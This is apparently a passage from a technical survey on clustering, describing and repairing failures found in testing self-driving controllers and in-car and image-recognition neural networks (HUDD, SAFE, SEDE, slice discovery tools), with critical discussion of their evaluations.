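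The table shows how much more the full method found than three alternatives. The first uses the learned adversary alone, the second trains the adversary and searches for starting conditions at the same time, and the third replaces the genetic algorithm in the second stage with random sampling.

| Compared with | Valid, unique failures | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary alone | 60–70% more | About 50% more |
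| Training and search at the same time | 11% more (first controller), 78% more (second) | About 20% more |
| Random sampling in the second stage | 31% more (second controller) | About 10% more, not significant |

The largest gain in the number of groups over any other method was 70%. For the second controller, the paper also reports 78% more failures than the learned adversary alone, which doesn't fit the range in the table. A genetic algorithm with a fixed list of actions found more valid failures than the adversary from Doreste's group, even though that adversary could react to the car. The adversary's reward didn't distinguish valid from invalid collisions, so the comparison is better evidence about the reward than about the value of reacting.

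Most of the additional failures that the genetic algorithm found were in groups that random sampling also reached. A tester who wants distinct failures could therefore probably sample the starting conditions at random and find nearly as many, though ten repeats may be too few to detect a real difference of 10%. Varying the starting conditions seems to matter more than how the search chooses them.

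Some of the gain in groups may come simply from having more failures, since the developers didn't compare equal-sized samples.

The number of groups also depends on how the developers tuned the method. They sorted about 100 scenarios by hand into seven groups, then chose the number of neighbours and the distance measure so that the algorithm reproduced those groups. It then divided roughly 200 unique failures per controller into about 12 groups. The tuning makes the groups resemble what people consider similar, but the developers don't report how closely the algorithm matched the labels or how it did on labelled scenarios that they hadn't used for tuning. They also don't report counts for other numbers of neighbours, whereas DreamTest's developers repeated their count with other values of k.

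### What the groups describe

The developers watched videos from representative groups and found five patterns:

- The car changes lane into a vehicle beside it.
- It fails to brake when the vehicle ahead slows down.
- It merges too closely in front of a vehicle, which then hits it from behind.
- It copies the adversary's lane change and collides with it.
- It moves aside to avoid the adversary, then changes lane while the adversary is still next to it. Only the second controller did this.

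These patterns are good summaries for an engineer, who can start from five descriptions instead of 200 videos. But most of them describe only the car's behaviour. The failure to brake comes closest to a triggering condition, since it includes another driver's action. The developers don't report how often the car crashes when a vehicle ahead slows down from a safe distance, or at which distances it avoids a crash.

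Estimating how often such events occur on real roads would require a fixed definition. Reimann and colleagues counted 9,364 dangerous cut-ins in the German recordings. Earlier studies of the same recordings found 144, 1,017 and 7,219 cut-ins, depending on how they defined a cut-in and whether and how they measured danger. The choice of definition could therefore change which group an engineer decides to repair first.

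A group is easier to test if its description can be turned back into a simulation run. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Kochenderfer, 2026) does this for a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins that ordinary random sampling missed. Principal component analysis then compressed the noise sequences that caused these collisions, and clustering grouped the compressed sequences. Reversing the compression produced a typical noise sequence for each group, and these sequences caused failures again in the same and similar scenarios. Dynasto's event strings can't be turned back into runs this way because they don't include distances or speeds.

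### Retraining the controller

The Dynasto paper reports no repair. Neither controller was retrained on the failures, so it is unknown whether the 12 groups correspond to 12 defects, two or one. Doreste's group attempted a repair in the earlier study, using its own adversary.

That adversary started as a copy of the car's controller and learned to combine good driving with causing collisions. It made the car crash in 95% of test runs on average, compared with 39% for an adversary that acted at random. Doreste and colleagues then continued the car's training against the most successful adversary. They did this ten times and tested each retrained controller in ten batches of 2,000 runs. Each controller's average failure rate was zero.

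The retrained car avoids collisions by slowing down to 20 metres per second, the lowest speed in the normal range, and staying behind the adversary. Before retraining, it usually accelerated to 30 within four seconds. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that the new behaviour may be worse driving if such adversaries are rare in real traffic. They suggest a smaller penalty for collisions, which would let the car drive faster at the risk of an occasional crash, but they didn't try it. They tested the retrained controllers only against the adversary from training, so a new adversary might still make them crash.

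The repair also provides little evidence about Dynasto's collision groups. Doreste's tests ended as soon as the car overtook the adversary, so the car could succeed by staying behind it at low speed. A slow car can still change lanes into a vehicle beside it, which is one of the main patterns Dynasto found. Testing the retrained controllers on Dynasto's recorded collisions would show which groups the slower driving removes.

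## Grouping, describing and repairing the errors of in-car cameras

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg grouped failures and used the groups to make a repair, which neither Doreste's group nor Dynasto's developers did. They worked with IEE, a company that makes car sensors and is developing cameras that watch the driver. Neural networks use the camera images to detect where the driver is looking, whether the eyes are closed and which way the head is turned.

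Engineers usually look through the failing images one by one for something they share, such as a shadow across the face. This is slow, and they can easily miss a cause that affects only a few images. The Luxembourg group built three tools to help. HUDD and SAFE sort failing images into root cause clusters, whose members presumably fail for the same reason. SEDE describes each cluster with a rule about the scene. All three also choose images for retraining the network.

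### Clustering by what the network relied on

HUDD groups images by the neurons that led the network to the wrong answer. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) reason that failures with the same cause should depend on the same neurons. Comparing pixels would work less well, because two photos of drivers with their heads turned the same way can differ in every pixel.

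The tool uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of the network's answer backwards, layer by layer, as relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among its input neurons in proportion to their contributions. A contribution is the input neuron's activation times the weight of the connection, with negative weights counted as zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 0.5, the other with activation 1 and weight 2. The contributions are 1 and 2, so the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 4.

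The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap, which can contain more than 43,000 numbers. HUDD measures how different two images are by the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. It then puts each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance.

HUDD uses a single score to choose both the number of clusters and the layer. For each cluster, it multiplies the average distance between images by the cluster's share of all images, then adds up the results and divides by the number of clusters. For each layer, HUDD stops adding clusters when the score no longer falls much. It then keeps the layer with the lowest score.

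The final division favours layers that produce many clusters. If one layer gives two clusters of equal size with an average internal distance of 4, its score is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. If another gives four clusters of equal size with the same internal distance, its score is 4/4 = 1. The second layer's score is better, although its clusters are no tighter.

HUDD found 14 to 20 clusters for each of five of the six networks. These five networks identify gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose, traffic signs and whether a person wears glasses. The sixth network marks 27 points on the face. HUDD clustered its failures separately for seven parts of the face and found 71 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would see between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images, depending on the network.

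### Matching clusters to simulator settings

The researchers checked the clusters on simulated images because the simulator records settings such as head angle and eye opening for every image. They first listed values at which they expected failures. For gaze, these included the borders between the eight directions the network distinguishes, and a head turned fully to one side.

A cluster counted as explained if it met two conditions. The variance of a listed setting had to be at least 50% lower within the cluster than among all failing images, and the cluster's average had to be close to one of the listed values. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters. (The paper counts 16 gaze clusters elsewhere.)

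The remaining clusters had visible patterns that the settings didn't capture. Both unexplained head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and stand out in greyscale. Some drowsiness clusters had narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no setting controls. In others, the eyelid partly covered the pupil. A program that reads only the settings would miss these patterns, but an engineer can notice them by looking at the images.

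The criterion for a match is quite lenient. The gaze borders lie 45 degrees apart, and a cluster counts as close if its average is within about 11 degrees of one. Half of all gaze angles are that close to a border, so a cluster bunched around an arbitrary angle would pass half the time. For head pose, the list covers two angles, and a cluster bunched in both would pass about three times in four by chance, not far below 15 of 17.

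Some of the explained clusters are also weak evidence of danger. Two of the gaze clusters shown in the paper contain eyes looking almost exactly along the border between two directions. A one-degree shift in the driver's gaze may then change the label without any change in the driving.

A third, more useful cluster contains eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network has no category. Under ISO 21448, this is an insufficiency of specification, because the developers left a case out of the task. More training images wouldn't help, and the developers would have to add a ninth category.

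### Clusters without access to the network

HUDD needs to read the network's neurons, and its relevance calculation has to suit each type of layer. Companies often buy finished networks that they can't modify. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, therefore replaced the heatmaps with features from a different network, VGG-16, which others had trained to recognise everyday objects. Their tool, SAFE, works as follows:

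1. It feeds each failing image to VGG-16 and records 512 numbers that describe the image.
2. It reduces these to 256 numbers by principal component analysis.
3. It groups the results with DBSCAN, which, like HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with their neighbours.

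The clusters can have any shape. SAFE chooses the distance using a plot of each image's distance to its nearest neighbour, then chooses the required number of neighbours by the silhouette score.

SAFE treats images in sparse regions as noise and assigns them to no cluster. In one example, ten images show an eye in an unusual position. They form a cluster if the required number of neighbours is ten or fewer; otherwise, SAFE drops them. Attaoui and colleagues consider a requirement above ten unlikely.

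Another drawback is that the features describe how an image looks, whereas a heatmap describes how the tested network processed it. The network could fail on two similar images for different reasons, and SAFE has no information that would separate them.

SAFE still did as well as HUDD or better. The table gives SAFE's medians over ten trainings of the networks, while HUDD's figures come from a single run because it was too slow to repeat. "Listed values covered" is the share of the expected trouble spots that at least one cluster matched.

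| Network | Clusters, HUDD / SAFE | Clusters explained, HUDD / SAFE | Listed values covered, HUDD / SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 16 / 25 | 86% / 86% | 71% / 92% |
| Drowsiness | 14 / 26 | 57% / 100% | 50% / 64% |
| Head pose | 17 / 24 | 88% / 90% | 60% / 80% |

SAFE also made more clusters for all three networks. Smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images, as Attaoui and colleagues point out, and more clusters can cover more values. The extra coverage is not always informative. In the drowsiness run they show in detail, SAFE covered three more values than HUDD, but two of these were borders between gaze directions, which should hardly matter to a network that only decides whether an eye is open.

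On the glasses network, SAFE divided roughly 800 failing photos into two clusters, compared with 14 for HUDD. These photos are real, so there are no simulator settings to show which division is better. A fairer comparison would plant known causes of failure beforehand and count how many each method recovers.

The group also tested whether people can recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. Nineteen doctoral students looked at sets of 5, 10 and 15 images from different clusters and picked a description for each set from a list. They were right 89%, 84% and 74% of the time, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, so five images seem to be enough. But an engineer with a new cluster would have to come up with the description without a list.

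### From a cluster to a rule

An engineer who looks at a cluster may notice that every head is turned but miss that the light always comes from the side. A program could find both patterns in simulated images by comparing their simulator settings, but real photos have no such settings. SEDE (Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for simulated images that the network processes in the same way as the photos.

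They tested it on one landmark network and two head-pose networks. Each network had trained mostly on simulated images, then on some real photos, and the failures came from further real photos. One head-pose network used a simple simulator with 13 settings, the other a more realistic one with 23. HUDD sorted the failing photos into 31 clusters, about ten per network. For each cluster, SEDE runs three genetic searches:

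1. The first search looks for 25 varied images that belong to the cluster. An image belongs if its heatmap is no further from the cluster's most central photo than that of the furthest photo in the cluster. Images outside the cluster score by their distance from it, and images inside score by how little they resemble their nearest neighbour.
2. The second search looks for a failing image near each of the 25 that also belongs to the cluster.
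3. The third search looks for an image close to each failing one that the network reads correctly. This image may lie outside the cluster.

The group wrote a new algorithm for the first search because NSGA-II spreads its candidates by their scores, not their settings. The new algorithm produced images for 27 of the 31 clusters, compared with 23 for NSGA-II and 26 for a version of NSGA-II with a diversity objective. The three searches took 80 hours on average with the simple simulator and 400 hours with the realistic one.

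A rule learner called PART then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. It builds part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, sets those images aside and repeats. In one of the paper's examples, it produces this list for a head-pose network:

1. Head turned more than 50.34 degrees: wrong.
2. Head turned less than 13.34 degrees: right.
3. Head tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30: wrong.
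4. Head tilted 60 degrees or less: right.
5. Anything else: wrong.

Each rule applies only to images that no earlier rule covers. SEDE joins the "wrong" rules into one expression, which a person can simplify. The simplified expression predicts a failure if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned between 13.34 and 50.34 degrees and tilted more than 60 degrees. The 30-degree threshold in rule 3 makes no difference, because rule 5 also predicts a failure for smaller turns.

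### Why the passing images are needed

The invented images below show what the third search contributes. A and B belong to a cluster of failures, and C and D are the passing images that the search found near them. E is a random image that the network reads correctly.

| Image | Head turned | Angle of the light | Eyes | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64° | 50° | blue | wrong |
| B | 75° | 70° | blue | wrong |
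| C | 57° | 50° | blue | right |
| D | 75° | 42° | blue | right |
| E | 10° | 20° | brown | right |

From A and B alone, a program can only describe the range they span, which includes blue eyes. Adding E doesn't help much because E differs from the failures in the head, the light and the eye colour, so "blue eyes" separates them as well as a rule about the head or the light.

C and D are much more informative. They also have blue eyes, so eye colour can't explain the failures. The network works in C, where the head is turned a little less, and in D, where the light comes from a lower angle. The rule must therefore combine head angle and light angle, with a threshold between 57 and 64 degrees for the head and between 42 and 50 degrees for the light. "Head turned more than 60 degrees and light above 45" fits all five images.

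But SEDE then puts some of the shared features back. If every driver in a cluster is looking up, the passing neighbours will probably be looking up too, so the rule learner will ignore this, though the failure may depend on it. SEDE therefore limits every setting that the rule doesn't mention to the range found among the failing images. In the table, this would bring back the blue eyes.

Accidental features stay out of the rule only if the failing images are varied. If 25 failing images are spread at random along an irrelevant setting, their range covers about 92% of it on average (24/26). With nine such settings, the rule covers only about half of the scenes it should (0.92⁹), and with twenty only about a fifth. The images in a cluster are probably less evenly spread than this, so the real loss may be larger. On the group's own measure of variety, the first search averaged only 0.014 for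 the head-pose network with the simple simulator, compared with 0.151 and 0.211 for the other two networks.

### Failure rates inside the described regions

SEDE produced a rule for 26 of the clusters. For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new simulated images that satisfied it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images. The table gives these accuracies as failure rates.

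| Network | Random images | Images that satisfy a rule, average | Lowest and highest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 13.0% | 50.0% | 20.2% and 93.8% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 14.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% and 66.0% |
| Landmarks | 56.8% | 74.0% | 60.8% and 98.0% |

The best rule lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 6.2%, and accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules. Most of the head-pose rules therefore meet the requirement, on new images, that scenes matching a condition fail much more often than scenes in general. The weaker rules are harder to call triggering conditions, because the network still read four out of five images correctly under the weakest head-pose rule. For landmarks, more than half of the random images already failed, so accuracy could not fall as far.

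These rates apply only to simulated images, although the clusters came from real photos. The head-pose network with the simple simulator misread 13% of random simulated images but 48% of real photos. Its rules pick out simulated scenes that it misreads about as often as real photos. Nobody has shown that real drivers who satisfy a rule are misread more often than other real drivers. The group could check this by estimating the head angle and lighting in a new set of photos.

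There is less evidence that SEDE meets the requirement that similar scenes outside the condition mostly pass. SEDE uses such scenes to learn the rule, but its evaluation doesn't measure how often new images generated just outside each region fail. The random images in the comparison mostly lie far from the region, so they provide little evidence about whether the thresholds are in the right place or whether the added ranges exclude scenes that also fail.

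SEDE best meets the requirement that engineers be able to estimate how often the condition occurs. Head angle and the direction of the light are observable, unlike the neuron relevances behind a HUDD cluster or the VGG-16 features behind a SAFE cluster. The paper makes no such estimate. Engineers couldn't get one from the head-pose photos, because the people in them sat in front of a camera and were asked to turn their heads in every direction. They would need recordings from ordinary driving for that.

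### Causes that no setting controls

SEDE can only describe what its simulator can draw. For four clusters, the first search found no images that belonged to them. All four came from networks trained with the simple simulator, and the researchers think the cause was its small number of settings. For a fifth cluster, the second search found no image that made the network fail. The cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't add to a face.

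Five of the 31 clusters therefore have no rule, but an engineer knows about them because HUDD still provides the photos. An error would be harder to notice if the search found simulated images with similar heatmaps but a different cause of failure. For example, a shadow on the cheek might affect the network much as an earring does. The rule would then describe the shadow, and might even do well on simulated images, although earrings caused the failures on the photos. SEDE couldn't detect this because it assigns images to clusters using only their heatmaps.

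The simulated images resembled the clusters as the method intends. Their heatmaps were closer to the central photo's than those of random failing simulated images were, by 81% and 55% for the two head-pose networks and 25% for landmarks. In 20 of the 26 clusters, at least a quarter of the settings varied less than half as much as in random images. This suggests that most failures depend on a combination of settings.

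### Retraining on the clusters

All three tools use the clusters to choose images for retraining. HUDD searches a large collection of new, unlabeled images for those whose heatmaps are closest to the clusters, and people label only those. HUDD then duplicates images from small clusters until every cluster has the same number, so that rare causes of error also influence the training.

The 2020 study compared HUDD with two baselines that used the same number of hand-labelled images. One trained the network on a random selection of images, and the other trained it only on the labelled images that it had misread. The table shows average accuracy on the test images over ten runs of each experiment, and includes only the better baseline for each network.

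| Network | Before | Best baseline | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD had the highest accuracy every time, but most of the improvement came from having more data. The clusters themselves added between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Landmark accuracy, for example, rose by 30 points with HUDD and by 29 with a random selection. The new images for the landmark and head-pose networks showed two computer-generated faces that had not appeared in training, which probably helped every method.

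Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD and the same baselines, also with ten repeats. SAFE selects the new images closest to the core points of its clusters. The researchers report that SAFE improved on the original networks by up to 35% and did better overall than the alternatives.

SEDE can generate new images from its rules, so it doesn't need a collection of them, and the simulator supplies the labels. In the 2022 study, the researchers added 50 images per rule to the real training photos and 5% of the original simulated images. They compared this with adding the same number of random simulated images and with adding images that HUDD selected from a random collection. For each method, they retrained the network three times, kept the version that did best on the test photos, and repeated this procedure ten times.

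| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

The largest gain was 18.65 percentage points. SEDE beat the better alternative by 6 to 10 points, a much bigger margin than HUDD's over its baselines. Retraining with random images made two of the networks worse, possibly because it discarded most of the original simulated images. Fahmy and colleagues think the random images contained too few difficult scenes to make up for this.

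The gains probably overstate how much the networks would improve on new drivers. The clusters came from failing test images, so SEDE's images target failures in the same test set that the group used to measure the improvement. Choosing the best of three versions by test accuracy inflates the results further, although it does so for all methods. The head-pose test photos also all show one person, because only two people in the collection sat close enough to the camera and the group needed one of them for training. The 18-point improvement on that person's face may not carry over to others.

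The retraining experiments also can't show that a particular cluster disappeared, because all three measured accuracy on the whole test set. For SEDE, the researchers could have generated another 500 images from each rule and run them through the retrained network to check whether the failure rate in each region had fallen.

The overall error counts show that retraining did not remove all the failures. The head-pose network with the realistic simulator misread about 245 of its 500 test photos before retraining and about 152 afterwards, so many of the original failures remained unless retraining caused about 150 new ones. The network with the simple simulator improved by only about 22 photos out of 242. Either retraining eliminated a few clusters and left the others, or it made the network slightly better at all of them.

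## Testing image clusters against planted causes and human judges

Nobody knows the true cause of most natural failures, so it is hard to check whether the system fails on all the images in a root cause cluster for the same reason. Researchers get around this by planting causes and checking whether the clusters match them, or by asking people to describe a group of failures and then testing the system on other images that fit the description.

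### Images altered to fail

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, planted nine causes of failure. They blurred images, darkened them, added noise, or shrank them inside a black border, as a faulty camera might. They also drew masks, sunglasses, eyeglasses or hands on drivers' faces and placed objects such as a washing machine on the rear seats of cars. The six networks they tested detect gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose, unattended children, steering angles and the positions of other cars. Each network suits only some of the alterations, which left 29 pairs of network and cause.

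The researchers altered only images that the network had read correctly. If the network misread the altered copy, the alteration must have caused the failure, because nothing else had changed. A pattern within a cluster is much weaker evidence of a cause. They then mixed the altered images with ordinary failures from the test set and clustered them with 99 different pipelines. Each pipeline combines three choices:

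1. **Features.** Four networks pre-trained on everyday photos (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception) can each turn an image into a list of numbers, with or without further training on the tested network's images. The alternatives are HUDD's heatmaps, heatmaps of the input pixels, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress images and restore them. This gives 11 options.
2. **Dimension reduction.** The pipeline uses principal component analysis, UMAP or nothing. UMAP arranges the images on a plane so that each stays close to its nearest neighbours.
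3. **Clustering.** The pipeline uses k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN.

Attaoui's group scored the clusters on purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. Coverage is the share of planted causes that each account for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. The table shows three ways to group ten blurred and ten darkened images.

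| Grouping | Average purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of all 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Two clusters, each with nine images of one kind and one of the other | 90% | 100% |
| Ten pairs, each of a single kind | 100% | 100% |

The last grouping scores best, although an engineer would have to look at ten clusters to find two causes. Purity and coverage don't penalise splitting, so a separate cluster for every image would score perfectly. The researchers therefore also counted the number of clusters per cause found.

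### One cause in six clusters

Seven pipelines had an average purity above 90%, and all of them used a pre-trained network without further training. In the table, a rare cause accounts for less than 18% of the failing images. To test rare causes, the group varied the number of images per cause at random.

| Network, reduction and clustering | Average purity | Planted causes found (of 29) | Clusters per cause found | Rare causes found |
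|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 6.2 | 85% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 6.6 | 71% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 5.6 | 82% |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 11.8 | 66% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, k-means | 93.2% | 17 | 1.1 | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 1.2 | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, k-means | 91.9% | 15 | 1.2 | 34% |

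The pipelines with k-means made too few clusters. For example, the one with VGG-16 and no dimensionality reduction made five clusters for the eight planted causes of head-pose failures, so it missed at least three. The pipelines with DBSCAN found nearly all the causes but split them across many clusters. The one with VGG-16 and UMAP made 77 clusters for the same eight head-pose causes and 174 clusters overall.

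Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters a minor drawback, since an engineer can understand a cluster at a glance and has 174 clusters to inspect instead of 1,990 altered images. This is reasonable if the aim is to miss nothing. But counting each cluster as a distinct defect would overstate the number of causes about sixfold, so studies that count clusters as unique failures may report too many.

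The last column overstates how well the pipelines handle rare causes, because 18% is not very rare. When a cause accounted for 5 to 20% of the failing images, the pipeline with VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN found it more than 90% of the time. Below 5%, no pipeline did well. DBSCAN discards the images of a rare cause as noise or adds them to another cluster, and k-means spreads them over the other clusters.

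### Natural failures near assumed trouble spots

The planted causes were also easy to see. The blur had a radius of 30 pixels, and the darkened images kept only 30% of their brightness. Such changes affect the whole image, so a network pre-trained on everyday photos can probably recognise them whatever the image shows. The researchers point out that heatmaps are at a disadvantage here, because the tested network may rely on different parts of the image for two blurred faces.

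The group therefore repeated the comparison on ordinary failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. It couldn't know the causes of these failures, so it reused its earlier tests' list of conditions it expected to cause failures, such as gaze angles near the border between two directions and eyes with the pupil mostly hidden by an eyelid. A cluster now counted as covering whichever setting was most common among its images, with no 90% threshold.

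The pipeline with VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN again had the best coverage (100%), with a purity of 87%. Other results changed a lot. A pipeline using an Xception network further trained on ordinary test images found 8% of the planted causes for these three networks but 95% of the assumed natural ones. The looser rule explains part of the difference, and the further training probably explains some of it too, since it taught the network features of unaltered images. A tester who chose a pipeline by its score on planted causes would have rejected this one, although its natural clusters had a purity of only 55%.

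The assumed causes vary in quality. Of the 5,371 gaze failures, 4,766 (89%) lay near a border between directions, well above the half expected by chance, so the borders do cause failures. In this test, 279 of the 283 drowsiness failures had a mostly hidden pupil, so any grouping of these images, even a random one, would have a purity of about 99%. The drowsiness results are therefore almost useless for judging which pipeline separates causes best.

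### Planting a weakness in the network

A cause can also be planted in the network instead of the images. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* to test slice discovery tools. These tools automatically look for slices, which are subsets of the data on which a model does badly, such as photos of stop signs in snow.

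The researchers generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to tell whether a picture contained a square. For each network, they chose one to three slices, such as "pictures with a square and a circle", and mislabeled every training picture in them. The trained networks were right about 99% of the time outside the slices and almost never inside them. Because the researchers knew every slice, they could also count false discoveries, which are groups that match no planted slice.

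They tested four tools on 100 such networks and counted a slice as found if at least 80% of its pictures were in groups where at least 80% of the pictures came from that slice. They then planted slices such as "elephants with people" in networks trained on real photos, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Tool | Slices found, simple pictures | False discoveries, simple pictures | Slices found, photos |
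|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four tools did much worse on photos, even with the lower thresholds. They also found fewer slices when a network had several. On the simple pictures, a significant part of the misses came from the tools merging several slices into one group. An engineer who sees such a group may describe only one of the causes, or something the causes happen to have in common.

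Plumb and colleagues leave open whether slices planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones, and there are reasons to doubt it. Networks with planted failures were wrong on nearly every picture in a slice, whereas the networks that SEDE examined were still correct on many of the images that satisfied its rules. A planted slice also has a sharp border and a definition written in advance. In a natural failure, several conditions may each contribute a little, and there is no list of causes to check the clusters against. Planted causes can therefore show that a tool fails even on easy cases, but a good score doesn't show that the tool will find natural causes.

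### Groups that look alike for the wrong reason

A group can also look coherent even when its visible trait has nothing to do with the failures. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 90% of the photos of zebras with people. If there are 200 such photos and a tool returns the 20 that the network misread, an engineer looking at them would conclude that people next to a zebra confuse the network, although it reads the other 180 correctly.

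Slice discovery tools are prone to this error because they search for groups with many failures. Such a group is a biased sample of the photos that fit its description, and the bias can't be detected from the group alone. The only remedy is to collect other photos that fit the description and measure their failure rate, which is the first of the three tests of a triggering condition.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this with descriptions written by people. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photos and wrote a description of where the network does badly. The network's task was to detect objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photos. The groups came from three sources:

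- *Domino* groups the photos by features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and by the tested network's errors.
- *PlaneSpot* uses the tested network's own features, reduced to two dimensions, and its confidence.
- The baseline was a random selection of photos on which the network had failed.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photos by how well they matched it. They inspected up to 80 of the top-ranked photos and kept the first 40 that fitted. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object.

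| Source of the groups | Descriptions that were correct | Photos per group that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only Domino produced a significantly higher share of correct descriptions than random failures did, but both tools produced significantly more photos that fitted. People who looked at random failures were still right about a third of the time, so part of the success with the tools comes from guesswork.

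The number of photos that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For the two tools, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos. This is a problem for earlier evaluations that relied on how coherent a group looks. The Luxembourg group's test with doctoral students, for example, measured whether they recognised what the images in a cluster had in common, but not whether the shared trait made the network fail. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), which introduced Barlow, includes a study with 14 Microsoft practitioners that ended in a satisfaction survey. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody checked whether the practitioners' hypotheses were correct.

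The participants also disagreed with each other. Three people described each group from the two tools, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. One engineer's description of a cluster is therefore a guess that colleagues may not share, and a team could collect several descriptions and test each.

The percentages are only approximate. The overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68% depending on how the matching photos were selected and what they were compared with, though Domino always came first. The photos also came from the same test set that the tools had searched, so a photo that suggested a description could count towards confirming it. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. Those descriptions may concern rare conditions,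 which a tester is most likely to have overlooked.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write many more descriptions than a person can. *Domino* (2022) could already generate them, but Johnson's group cites later work in which such descriptions were often nonsensical. *HiBug2* (2025) has a GPT model tag each image and then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. Its developers acknowledge that some tags are wrong but argue that a few mistakes hardly change a group's average. This is true of random mistakes, but it would not hold if the tagging model and the tested network were confused by the same images.

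Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, start with the descriptions and then look for matching failures. Their tool finds errors in object detection as follows:

1. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". It adds others based on captions of a sample of the images.
2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judges whether each object fits each condition. Its preference for "yes" over "no" becomes a matching score between 0 and 1.
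3. The tool keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the matching score rises.

The third step compares weak matches with strong ones, which is stricter in principle than counting errors within a group. But the tool measures how steeply errors rise within small windows of similar scores and uses the steepest rise. Suppose a window holds five objects with scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the detector misses only the fourth. The fitted line then has a slope of 2, ten times the required 0.2, so one chance error can be enough to confirm a condition.

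To test the tool, three researchers defined 42 conditions, half of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. In the detection test, the tool produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% matched one of the researchers' conditions. Together, the descriptions covered 90% of those conditions. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched a condition, and covered 71% of the conditions. The language model that wrote the tool's descriptions also judged what counted as a match, so it may have favoured its own wording.

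The benchmark also makes the weakness in the third step harder to see. Zhang and colleagues corrected every detector error that belonged to none of the listed conditions, so few stray errors remain that could confirm an unrelated description by chance. This may be why a stricter statistical test was barely better (an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.77). With a real detector's errors, the difference could be larger. The tool also verifies its descriptions on the same images in which it found the errors, so its scores don't show how often the descriptions would hold on new images.

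The researchers applied one description, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to a separate set of training images. They then trained a detector further, giving extra weight to the images that matched the description. Average precision for bicycles, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training that weighted all bicycle images equally. The description was useful for choosing training images. However, the researchers report the gain only for bicycles as a whole, so it is unclear how much the detector improved at finding partly hidden ones.

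## Repairing an aircraft taxiing system from its simulated failures

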